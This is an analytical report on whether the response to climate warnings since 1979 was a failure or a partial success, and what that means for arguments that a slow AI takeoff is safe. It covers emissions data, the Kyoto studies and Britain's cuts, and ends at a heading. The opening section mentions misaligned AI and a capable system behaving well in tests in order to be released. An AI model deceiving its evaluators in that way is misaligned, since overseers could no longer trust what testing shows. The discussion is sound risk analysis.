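# Was the response to climate warnings a failure or a partial success, and what follows for slow AI takeoff?

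## What is being scored, and why it matters to the argument about slow AI takeoff

Climate change is one of the longest and best-documented cases of governments being warned about a future danger. In 1979 a panel of scientists chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US government that rising carbon dioxide would warm the planet substantially, and later assessments have made the warning firmer. Governments responded with treaties and targets, but missed many of the targets. Some also subsidised early solar and wind power, which later became cheap, and analysts now expect less warming by 2100 than they once did. People who know this record well still disagree about whether to call it a failure or a partial success.

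Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it over years or decades, which is known as a slow takeoff. They find this somewhat reassuring because there would be time to notice and fix problems. Others reply that societies waste such time, and they cite climate change as an example. The strength of that reply depends partly on whether the response to climate warnings failed or partly succeeded.

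### The slow-takeoff argument

Put as premises, the reply runs like this:

1. Advanced AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that they may pursue goals their makers did not intend.
2. A slow takeoff would give people years of warning.
3. Competition between firms and between states would discourage them from using those years for caution.
4. Societies have had long warning periods before, and have wasted them.

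Conclusion: a slow takeoff does not make people safe.

Optimists can accept the second premise, and usually start from it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of the reasoning in debates about AI risk, lists their basic inference that, without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, argue that safety researchers in a slow takeoff would know much better what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. They add that concern would spread well beyond specialists, perhaps to the level of public support for work on climate change or higher, and that total safety work might grow a hundredfold or more. According to the slow-takeoff argument, people would have this time but would not use it well.

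Climate change is evidence for the fourth premise only. The first premise is about machines, and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) supports it with technical considerations, for instance that developers can train systems they do not understand, and that a capable system might behave well in tests in order to be released. The response to climate change does not make these more or less likely. The second premise concerns how fast AI improves and how much of the improvement outsiders can see.

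The third premise is closer to the climate case. Carlsmith compares AI developers, who might not bear all the harm from the risks they take, to emitters, who do not bear all the harm their emissions cause. But he also notes that a large enough AI failure could hurt the decision-makers themselves, perhaps immediately, whereas emitters suffer little from their own emissions, and only later. How hard AI firms will race depends on what they stand to gain and lose, which we can't learn from the climate record.

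The remaining premise, the fourth, is a generalisation from history. Some support for it does not depend on any single case. A Wilson Center report on slow-moving threats argues that such problems seldom move people to act, even when they get attention, because human brains are "simply not wired to notice and respond to large, slow-moving threats". But to show that people did fail to act, and not just why they would, the argument needs cases, and climate change is an obvious one. Whether it supports the premise depends largely on what "wasted" means.

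### How slow is slow?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count anything lasting years or decades as slow. Their definition is the one that matters for the argument above, and it covers the longer part of Bostrom's moderate range and the shorter part of his slow range.

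The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth rather than elapsed time. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes it in full. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within a four-year period that ends before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The world economy has lately grown at around 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. So a takeoff that is "slow" by this test would still be far faster than anything in modern economic history, and the time between the two doublings could be short.

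The test rules out a jump with no gradual build-up. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in estimates of past world output, meaning times when the economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the data for the earlier one are sparse.

A takeoff can meet one definition without meeting the other. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, an essay, complains that people often say "slow" when they mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff could well arrive sooner. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise the separate possibility that capabilities could climb quickly inside laboratories before the economy shows much effect. In that case, mainly insiders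 would get the years of warning.

A comparison with climate change should use calendar time, because institutions work on calendar time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about legislation and public deliberation, which nobody can speed up at will. Institutions have had 47 years to respond to the climate warning since the Charney report. A three-decade takeoff would give them a comparable period, unlike a five-year one.

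### Competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is the incentive to take a risk because a rival will take it anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a simple model in which two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than AI does at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

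In an invented example, profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms keep level with safety, a policy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they run no risk and their profits grow by 5% a year. Racing therefore adds five percentage points of growth but brings a yearly chance of losing everything. Once that chance, suitably averaged over the race, exceeds 5% a year, both firms would do better if both paced.

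The firms may still race. A firm that pauses while its rival races gives up profit without reducing the danger, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. For a range of risks above the 5% line, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone. Mutual pacing is also an equilibrium in part of that range, so the firms could end up in either. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high enough that a firm with a clear lead would rather stop and wait.

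So the third premise holds only under some conditions. In the model, faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour restraint. Secrecy works against it, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a lead before its rival responds.

Evidence from outside the model is also mixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. People in the industry have at least noticed the problem. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition by late July asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow development,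 but no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh report that by September the heads of several leading American AI firms had spoken in favour of pacing.

But Carlsmith points out that drug companies compete hard to be first without a general collapse in safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces have set a high enough minimum standard.

A warning does not necessarily reduce the pressure to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and concludes that even a limited AI disaster would change little unless it led to liability rules or other measures that changed the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk can by itself move firms from racing to pacing. The two models make different assumptions about how much the loser of a race still has to protect.

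### What makes the planet warm, and how analysts project it

Warming from carbon dioxide (CO2) depends more on the total amount people have ever emitted than on the amount they emit in any one year. Oceans and land absorb roughly half of each year's emissions, but much of the remainder stays in the air for centuries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated in 2021 that each trillion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The world emits around 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds a little under 0.02°C.

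Halving CO2 emissions therefore halves the rate of further warming, but not the total. Temperatures keep rising until net emissions (what people emit minus what they deliberately remove from the air) reach about zero, then roughly level off instead of falling. Some other gases behave differently. Methane, for example, is potent but breaks down within about a decade, so cutting it can lower temperatures fairly soon. A decade of delay in cutting CO2, however, has a lasting effect unless somebody later removes the gas.

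Figures for "expected warming by 2100" are measured from the late nineteenth century, and several kinds are easily confused. A baseline scenario models a future with no climate policy, or with none beyond a given date. A current-policy projection assumes that governments keep the policies now in force and add no more. A pledge-based projection assumes that they also do what they have promised, and is normally lower. Comparing a baseline from one year with a pledge-based figure from another can make progress look much larger than it was, because part of the apparent fall would consist of promises.

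None of these is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without any response to the warnings and can't be observed. A baseline scenario is often the nearest substitute, but it may be a poor one. If the modellers assumed too much coal, comparing their baseline with the present path overstates the emissions that policy avoided. The comparison can also understate them, if the baseline already includes cheap solar panels that exist only because of earlier subsidies.

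### Two readings of the record

People who call the response a failure think the warnings were in effect wasted. Governments knew enough to act by the 1980s and agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but global emissions kept rising for decades. Because warming depends on cumulative CO2 emissions, later effort cannot simply make up for those years. People who hold this view tend to discount the fall in projected warming, saying that part of it reflects unrealistic early baselines and part came from technology that would have improved anyway.

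People who call the response a partial success accept that it was late and remains insufficient, but they argue that it has substantially lowered expected warming. They think this matters because climate damage depends mostly on how much warming occurs, and 3.5°C would be a good deal worse than 2.5°C, which is already bad. They also credit policy for much of the fall in clean energy prices, since governments created the early markets in which manufacturers learned to cut costs.

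Both sides can agree on nearly all the measured emissions and temperatures. They disagree about what to compare the record with, and how much of the improvement to credit to people responding to the warnings.

### Four yardsticks

The simplest way to score the response is to compare the outcome with the agreed target. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments committed to holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Distance from a target is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it depends on how ambitious the target was, so a government can score well by promising little.

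Improvement on the counterfactual is the amount of warming the response has avoided. It is the natural test of whether warnings do any good, but it is also the test with the least certain result.

Response lag is the time between a credible warning and a specified level of effective action. The lag from the Charney report to the first climate treaty was 13 years, while the lag to net-zero emissions is still growing. Of the four yardsticks, this one applies most directly to AI, where the length of the takeoff sets a deadline for action.

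The last is distance from an economic optimum, the path on which cutting one more tonne of emissions would cost as much as the damage that tonne would do. Societies that fall short of it have missed cuts worth making. Published estimates of the optimum range from below 2°C of warming to above 3°C, largely because economists value future harm differently and assume different damages.

The same record can fail by one of these standards and pass by another. Suppose a world set a target of 2°C, would have warmed by 4°C without any action, and is now heading for 2.8°C. It will miss its target by 0.8°C, but it has avoided 1.2°C of the 2°C it needed to avoid, or 60%. Now suppose the 4°C estimate was too high, and the world would have warmed by only 3.2°C without action. The target and the expected warming are unchanged, but the share avoided drops to a third. If serious policy began 30 years after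 the first warning, the response lag is poor in either case. An economist who puts the optimum at 2.7°C would call the outcome nearly right, while one who puts it at 1.8°C would call it an expensive mistake.

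## 1979 to 2009: warnings, a treaty and rising emissions

### The Charney report

By the late 1970s several groups of scientists had forecast that rising CO2 would warm the planet, and the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable the forecasts were. The academy convened a panel of nine scientists, chaired by Charney, which met for five days in July 1979 at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. One member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later became the first chairman of the IPCC.

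Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, confined themselves to the physics. They asked how much the planet would eventually warm if the CO2 in the air doubled, and started from a simple equation:

warming = extra heating ÷ λ

Doubling CO2 adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre. The number λ (lambda) is the additional heat the planet loses to space for each degree it warms. If only temperature changed, λ would be about 4 and the planet would warm by 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and this roughly halves λ and doubles the warming to 2°C. Snow and ice also shrink, so the surface reflects less sunlight. With that included, the group put λ at 1.7, give or take 0.8, which means warming of about 2.4°C, with a range of 1.6°C to 4.5°C.

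The panel gave more weight to three-dimensional computer models of the atmosphere. It had five sets of results, three from Syukuro Manabe's group at a US government laboratory and two from James Hansen's at NASA, ranging from about 2°C to 3.9°C. The panel thought that Manabe's models probably understated some of the feedbacks and that Hansen's overstated them. So it took 2°C as the lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's two models, as the upper bound. It then added a margin for error of half a degree at the bottom and a full degree at the top, where high clouds were the main worry. This gave an estimate of 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C, though the panel called its bounds "at best informed guesses".

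They were good guesses. The IPCC's 2021 assessment also gave a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Four decades of research had roughly halved the width of the range.

The panel did not forecast emissions, and said it was not competent to predict how human society would develop. It gave only conditional dates for a doubling of atmospheric CO2. If fossil fuel use grew by 4% a year, as it had until a few years earlier, CO2 would double by about 2030. Growth of 2% would delay the doubling by 15 to 20 years, and constant use would delay it until well into the twenty-second century. The panel also did not estimate the damage from warming, predict changes for particular regions or recommend a policy.

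The closest thing to advice is in the foreword by the meteorologist Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study. He wrote, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." His reason was that the ocean absorbs enough heat to potentially delay visible warming by decades. By the time anyone could feel the warming, the CO2 already in the air would make much more of it inevitable. A government that waited to see warming would therefore act late, however quickly it moved afterwards.

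### From expert warning to public issue

The US government did wait. In 1980 Congress asked the academy for a fuller study, and a committee under the physicist William Nierenberg delivered *Changing Climate* in 1983. The committee accepted the 1979 range for warming but advised research rather than a move away from fossil fuels, reasoning that the benefits of a few more years of learning would outweigh the harm from delay. The historian Naomi Oreskes and colleagues have since argued that Nierenberg steered the committee towards complacency. His defenders reply that the conclusions reflected what the committee's members believed. The government now had two expert reports that agreed on the physics but not on whether it was safe to wait.

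Global emissions dipped slightly in the early 1980s, because oil was expensive and there was a recession, and then started rising again.

In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria. They concluded that the combined effect of CO2, methane and other greenhouse gases could match a doubling of CO2 as early as the 2030s, and urged governments to start considering a global treaty. The meeting's sponsors then set up a small advisory group on greenhouse gases, a forerunner of the IPCC.

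The issue reached the wider public in the hot, dry American summer of 1988. On 23 June Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. A few days later, scientists and officials at a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global CO2 emissions by 2005. This was the first prominent numerical target, but no government had agreed to it, and by 2005 emissions had risen by about a third.

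Governments created the IPCC later in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. Under "business as usual", the IPCC expected the world to warm by about 0.3°C per decade during the twenty-first century. It also calculated that holding CO2 in the air at its 1990 level would require an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60%, far more than governments were discussing. Since then the world has warmed by somewhat over 0.2°C per decade, partly because several greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the scenario assumed, including the chlorofluorocarbons, which governments phased out to protect the ozone layer.

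### What governments promised, and what emissions did

The table gives CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry, and the concentration of CO2 in the air at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, in parts per million. (Charney and his colleagues used a slightly lower concentration for 1979, about 334.)

| Year | Emissions (billion tonnes of CO2) | CO2 in the air (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 19.6 | 337 |
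| 1990 | 22.7 | 354 |
| 2000 | 25.5 | 370 |
| 2009 | 31.3 | 388 |

Emissions grew by a little over 1% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, and by more than 2% a year from 2000 to 2009, even though 2009 was a recession year. China's industrialisation accounts for much of the acceleration. Growth over the full 30 years averaged about 1.6% a year, well below the 4% that the Charney panel had taken as the recent trend. The warnings should not be credited with that difference, because growth had already slowed by the early 1980s, before any government had a serious climate policy.

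In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but did not specify that level. Developed countries also accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. As a group they met this aim, but only because the economies of the former Soviet bloc had collapsed. US greenhouse gas emissions rose by about 15% over the decade.

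The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 replaced the aim with binding limits. Thirty-seven industrialised countries were to cut their emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no limits. Months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted them or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush withdrew US support in 2001. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by countries with at least 55% of the industrialised group's 1990 emissions. Without the United States, it could reach that threshold only if Russia ratified. Russia did so in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in early 2005.

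The countries that stayed in the treaty did well on paper, but mostly by meeting lenient targets. De Silva and Tenreyro (2021), in *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes*, could calculate comparable targets for 30 of them. Together these countries emitted 8.9 billion tonnes in 2012, against a permitted total of about 10.1 billion. Russia's emissions had fallen so far since 1990 that the 30 targets combined allowed a 7% increase from 2005. Without Russia, the targets required a cut of about 5.5%. Nearly every country whose target allowed it to emit more than in 2005 met that target, but only a few countries had targets below their 2005 emissions and met them.

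Defenders of the protocol say that critics hold it to the wrong standard. According to Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, it was meant to reduce emissions in industrialised countries, not globally, and to prepare for later negotiations that would include everyone else. That defence is fair to the negotiators, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the world used its time well, because in 2009 there was still no agreement covering the other countries.

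Governments went to Copenhagen that December hoping to conclude one. They came away with the Copenhagen Accord, a short political statement that the conference took note of but did not adopt. It recognised 2°C as a limit for warming and invited countries to submit voluntary pledges for 2020. De Silva and Tenreyro calculate that the participating countries produced about 82% of world emissions, compared with 24% for the countries with Kyoto targets. The pledges were modest, and those the two economists could quantify added up to a cut of about 4% from 2010 levels, or 10% if other countries also acted and gave help. Global emissions kept rising over the following decade.

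### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

Meeting a target doesn't show that the target changed anything. To measure Kyoto's effect, economists have to estimate what the same countries would have emitted without it. Comparing them with countries that had no targets would be misleading, because before 1997 emissions were fairly flat in rich countries but already climbing in developing ones. Governments that expected to meet their targets easily may also have been more willing to ratify.

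Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso (2015), in *Did the Kyoto Protocol fail?*, dealt with this by matching countries that had targets with countries that had none but had similar growth in income, population and emissions. They compared how emissions changed in the two groups, using data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009, and found that countries with targets emitted about 7% less than they otherwise would have.

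Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, reached the same figure using a different method. They used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept Kyoto targets. They reasoned that governments that favor international treaties tend to join both, while joining the court should not itself affect emissions. Grunewald and Martinez-Zarzoso consider this a weak test, partly because only 12 of the 40 countries in the sample had no Kyoto obligations.

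The main challenge to these results comes from Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*. They think the two groups of countries were already diverging before the treaty, and that earlier researchers mistook the continuing divergence for a 7% effect of Kyoto. For each of 15 Western countries, they constructed a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of places without targets, with the weights chosen so that its emissions before the treaty nearly matched the country's. If the country's emissions then fell below its twin's, the gap would be the effect of the treaty.

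Almer and Winkler built one set of twins from developing countries and another from individual US states, which are closer to European countries in wealth and past emissions. They also tested for an effect starting in 1997, in the year of ratification, or when the protocol entered into force. They found no lasting, statistically significant effect in any of the 15 countries under any of these choices. The same method detected the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions, so it can pick up a large shock, but it is less clear whether it could pick up a 7% change in a single country.

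Maamoun's *The Kyoto protocol* (2019) used a related method to estimate the effect on all the ratifying countries together, and again found emissions about 7% lower than they would have been without the treaty. Pooling the countries makes a small shared effect easier to see. This looks like the best reason to think the effect was real, although Almer and Winkler's worry about diverging trends is also serious.

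Two other estimates are larger, but both should be read with some care. De Silva and Tenreyro find that signing Kyoto was associated with emissions 34% lower than in countries that did not sign, though they explain that much of this gap comes from the steep rise among the non-signatories. They also find that signatories' emissions were already lower in the year before the protocol took effect. They attribute this to governments having known their targets since 1997, but the same pattern would appear if Almer and Winkler were right. Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, account for countries ratifying in different years and estimate a reduction of about 9%. But they include developing countries that ratified without taking on a target, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from binding limits. They find no clear effect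 from the Doha Amendment, which extended Kyoto to 2020.

Even a real 7% cut at home might not have helped the climate if production moved abroad. Aichele and Felbermayr also measured carbon footprints, which count the emissions caused anywhere in the world by what a country's people consume. Kyoto did not lower these. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points, and they conclude that the protocol had at best no effect on global emissions. Their companion study of trade between pairs of countries, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), estimates that binding targets increased the carbon embodied in imports from countries without targets by around 8%. This effect is hard to isolate because most members ratified in 2002, just after China had joined the World Trade Organization, and Western imports from China would have risen sharply with or without a climate treaty.

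The countries with targets produced about 24% of world emissions in 2005, so even if the 7% saving was real and none of those emissions moved abroad, it would have cut the world total by a little under 2%. Global emissions were growing by more than that every year.

### The case that the warnings were wasted

Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation*, make the most thorough case that the response failed. The 23 researchers, whose fields range from energy modelling to political science, start by comparing emissions before and after 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report. People emitted 872 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 from 1990 to 2019, more than the 804 billion tonnes they emitted in the previous 240 years. Annual emissions rose by about 60% over those three decades. By the IPCC's central estimate, the 1990 to 2019 emissions alone add about 0.4°C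 of warming.

They also argue that the delay changed the task. If governments had acted decisively around 1990, moderate cuts and a gradual move away from fossil fuels could have prevented much of the warming that is now locked in. They calculate that by 2021, wealthy countries would have had to cut emissions by more than 10% every year to keep to the Paris goals and leave poorer countries a fair share. Delay has this effect because CO2 accumulates, and this is probably the most important point in the case that the response failed.

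Stoddard and colleagues most often explain the rise in emissions by pointing to power. They describe how, from at least 1989, fossil fuel companies and allied think tanks in the United States organised a campaign to deny climate science, and how companies later lobbied against climate policies while claiming to support the Paris Agreement. Oil-exporting states were able to stall the negotiations because decisions needed consensus. Wealthy countries had promised to lead, but they made small cuts and repeatedly gave poorer countries less money than they had pledged, which left developing countries little reason to limit their own emissions. Stoddard and colleagues say the United States did the most to undermine action, but they also criticise the European Union and China.

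The article also describes causes other than deliberate obstruction. The richest tenth of the world's population has caused as much as half of all emissions since 1990, and wealthy people are among those least exposed to the harm. Modellers produced scenarios in which future machines or forests would remove huge amounts of CO2 from the air, which made delaying cuts look acceptable. The article argues that a near-universal commitment to economic growth lay behind all of this.

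Many documented cases support the claims about lobbying and broken promises. The claim about growth is much harder to test because there is no comparable world that gave up growth. Stoddard and colleagues say they favoured contributors who could criticise orthodox thinking, so their unorthodox conclusions are not surprising.

A bigger limitation is that Stoddard and colleagues measure failure against 1990 rather than against what would have happened without a response. Emissions rose by 60% while the world economy more than doubled. Some of that difference would have appeared anyway, as economies shifted towards services and equipment became more efficient, but the comparison with 1990 doesn't show how much. Stoddard and colleagues acknowledge that the treaties had some effect. Countries complied fully with their legal obligations under Kyoto, and each major negotiation prompted a wave of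 national legislation. In De Silva and Tenreyro's data, 18 countries had at least one climate law by the end of the 1980s, and 119 had one by the end of 2009. Some governments had also begun to subsidise solar and wind power, which were still expensive.

Still, the record up to 2009 strongly suggests that the response was a failure. Thirty years after the Charney report, the only binding limits covered about a quarter of the world's emissions, their effect was modest at most, and emissions were growing faster than at the start of the period. The case for partial success depends mainly on what happened later, or on investments made in these years that only produced results afterwards.

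### When did the clock start?

The choice of 1979 as the date of the warning, which this report has used so far, is debatable. The Charney report was a short technical assessment for one government, written before people had noticed any warming. Hansen's testimony in 1988 reached the public. The IPCC report of 1990 was the first assessment that governments had jointly commissioned, and it is hard to see how any of them could have claimed ignorance after that. The date could also be earlier than 1979, since President Johnson's science advisers described the problem in 1965.

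The case for an early start received a lot of attention in 2018, when the New York Times Magazine devoted an entire issue to *Losing Earth*, by the novelist and journalist Nathaniel Rich. Rich argued that the world came close to solving climate change between 1979 and 1989, when the basic science was settled, some prominent Republicans wanted action, and the oil industry had not yet mounted its campaign of denial. His account ends in November 1989 at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, where environment ministers met to consider freezing industrialised countries' emissions by 2000. The US delegation, with support from Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union, kept the firm commitment out of the final declaration. Rich put much of the blame on human nature, and on people's inability to make sacrifices now for later generations.

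Historians and other critics disputed both Rich's claim that an agreement was close and his claim that human nature prevented it. The Reagan administration, in office for most of the 1980s, was hostile to environmental regulation and had sharply cut federal spending on solar energy. Oil companies had studied the problem themselves since the 1970s, and by 1989 they and other firms were organising against emission limits. The critics therefore blamed a particular group of people with money at stake, rather than human nature, for blocking the agreement. They also thought Rich mistook the hopes of a small circle of American scientists and lobbyists for the state of world politics.

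The proposed freeze by 2000 would not have solved the problem by itself, which is another reason for doubt. Developed countries accepted a similar aim three years later and, as a group, achieved it without much effort. Most of the growth in emissions after 2000 came from countries that the freeze would not have covered. Still, an agreement at Noordwijk might have led to stronger ones sooner.

The choice of date makes a large difference to the response lag:

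| Milestone | Years from 1979 | Years from 1988 | Years from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First national carbon taxes, in Finland and Poland (1990) | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| UN climate convention (1992) | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Binding Kyoto targets in force (2005) | 26 | 17 | 15 |
| Pledges covering most of the world's emissions (2009–10) | 30–31 | 21–22 | 19–20 |
| Net-zero global emissions (not reached by 2026) | more than 47 | more than 38 | more than 36 |

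Governments were quick to agree that there was a problem if we count from 1990, but slow if we count from 1979. From either date, they were slow to do anything binding about it. Counting from 1990 is fairer to politicians, who can hardly act on a technical report that most of them have never heard of, but 1979 is the more relevant date for a slow AI takeoff. There too, the first credible warnings may come from a few specialists before the public has seen any harm, and the time those warnings take to spread would use up some of the time available to act.

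The disputed decade, 1979 to 1989, had less direct effect on the climate than one might expect from the argument over it. Fossil CO2 emissions in those years came to roughly 220 billion tonnes, enough for about 0.1°C of warming, and no plausible policy would have prevented all of that. Starting early would have helped mainly by reducing later emissions, since power stations built in the 1980s were still burning coal decades later.

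## Since the 1990s: emissions peak and fall in rich countries

Britain helped the United States block the emissions freeze at Noordwijk in 1989, but it has since cut its greenhouse gas emissions by more than half. Most other rich countries also emit less than they once did, though few have cut as much. These declines are good evidence that governments can respond to climate warnings, provided climate policy caused a fair part of them and the emissions did not simply move abroad.

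The table gives fossil CO2 emissions in billions of tonnes. The 2025 figures are approximate.

| | Peak year | At the peak | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1971 | 0.66 | 0.30 | −55% |
| Germany | 1979 | 1.12 | 0.57 | −49% |
| European Union (today's 27 members) | 1979 | 4.1 | 2.4 | −41% |
| United States | 2005 | 6.1 | 5.0 | −19% |
| Japan | 2013 | 1.32 | 0.95 | −28% |

The peak years are weak evidence of which countries responded to the warnings. British and German emissions peaked before any government had a climate policy. *Drivers of declining CO2 emissions in industrial countries* (Le Quéré, Korsbakken and colleagues, 2019) attributes the early European declines to a switch from coal to oil, gas and nuclear power. Japan's emissions peaked late because it shut its nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and burned more fossil fuel. But in 1990 British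 and German emissions were still no more than about a tenth below their peaks, so most of the decline came later, when climate policy could have played a part.

The number of countries with falling emissions has grown. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while their fossil CO2 emissions fell significantly, up from 22 in the previous decade. These 40 produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. Starting the count in 2019 raises the number to 59, but not all of those declines are statistically significant. Lamb's *Which countries have reduced emissions?* found that most declines lasting at least ten years were in Europe or among members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. Emissions in many other high-income countries had not yet peaked.

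Some headline figures make progress look much greater. Green, in *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*, reports an analysis by the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank. The 92% includes economies whose emissions are still rising, but more slowly than their output, which can continue indefinitely without emissions ever falling.

### How Britain halved its emissions

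By 2025 British greenhouse gas emissions were 54% below their 1990 level, while the economy had grown by 95% (Evans and Nam, 2026, *UK emissions fall 2.4% in 2025 as coal hits 400-year low*). Most of the cuts in recent decades came from electricity generation.

The decline began with little help from climate policy. From 1991, power companies built many gas-fired stations because gas was cheap, turbines had improved, and the government had privatised the industry and changed the rules on burning gas for electricity. Gas emits roughly half as much CO2 as coal per unit of electricity, so this "dash for gas" lowered emissions.

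Le Quéré and colleagues found that lower energy use mattered most from 2005 to 2015. Some of this reduction came from greater efficiency. Evans and Nam calculate that Britain's demand for gas has fallen by nearly two-fifths since 2010, with better home boilers and insulation accounting for about a third of the fall. Half came from power stations, which needed less gas as renewables expanded and people used less electricity.

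Britain then nearly stopped burning coal, going from 37 million tonnes in 2015 to just under 1 million in 2025. Power stations had burned most of it, and the last coal-fired one closed in September 2024. A tonne of coal releases a little over two tonnes of CO2, so burning less coal cut annual emissions by roughly 80 million tonnes. Total greenhouse gas emissions fell by about 150 million tonnes over the decade, and coal accounted for slightly more than half of that fall.

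Industrial decline played a smaller part, at least since 2015. The slowdown in steelmaking explains only 14% of the fall in coal use over that period, or less than a tenth of the fall in total emissions. Industrial decline has become more important recently, because two of the last British blast furnaces closed in 2024. H2 Bulletin's *UK Greenhouse Gas Emissions Fall 2% in 2025* reports official figures showing a 12% drop in industrial emissions that year, due largely to blast furnace closures. Such closures do little for the climate if Britain then imports steel made in foreign blast furnaces.

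The Climate Change Act of 2008 is the best known of the relevant laws. It legally bound later governments to a long-term target and a series of five-year limits on emissions, but left them to decide how to make the cuts. The carbon price floor of 2013 acted more directly by taxing the fuel that power stations burned, on top of what they already paid for permits in the EU's carbon market. In 2015 the tax rose to about £18 per tonne of CO2. Because coal emits about twice as much CO2 as gas, the tax made many coal plants more expensive to run than gas plants.

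*Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) detected sudden drops in British power-sector emissions in 2015 and 2016. Earlier researchers had credited most of the effect to the carbon price floor. But around the same time Britain was also subsidising renewables, tightening air pollution standards and announcing an end to coal power, so it's hard to say how much any one policy would have achieved alone.

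### Did the emissions move abroad?

Rich countries may only look cleaner because they now import goods they used to make. Territorial emissions, those released inside a country, would not show this, but carbon footprints, also called consumption emissions, would.

The objection is largely right for the 1990s and early 2000s. Aichele and Felbermayr's finding that Kyoto did not lower carbon footprints comes from that period, and British consumption emissions rose from 1990 until 2007. Evans and Nam report that consumption emissions have since fallen by about as many tonnes as territorial emissions. Le Quéré and colleagues note that the effect of trade on emissions stopped growing around 2005 in most developed economies.

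The next table compares the two measures for the same five economies, using rounded estimates for 2022 in billions of tonnes of CO2. The last column shows how far territorial emissions had fallen since the peak.

| | Territorial | Consumption | Gap | Fall since peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Germany | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| European Union | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
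| United States | 5.1 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Japan | 1.06 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

In every case the fall is larger than the gap between consumption and territorial emissions. So even if the whole gap had opened up since the peak, offshoring could not explain the whole decline. The United States and Japan were already net importers of carbon when their emissions peaked, so offshoring explains less of their decline than the table might suggest. The offshoring objection is strongest for Britain, where consumption emissions are about 50% higher than territorial ones.

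Consumption figures also have gaps. Our World in Data's *Consumption-based CO₂ emissions* (2025) explains that they leave out land use and do not assign international flights and shipping to any country. People in rich countries do much of the world's flying, so both measures somewhat understate those countries' emissions. Neither measure isolates the effect of fuel prices. When rich countries burn less coal and oil, prices tend to fall, and people elsewhere may burn more.

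### How much of the decline did policy cause?

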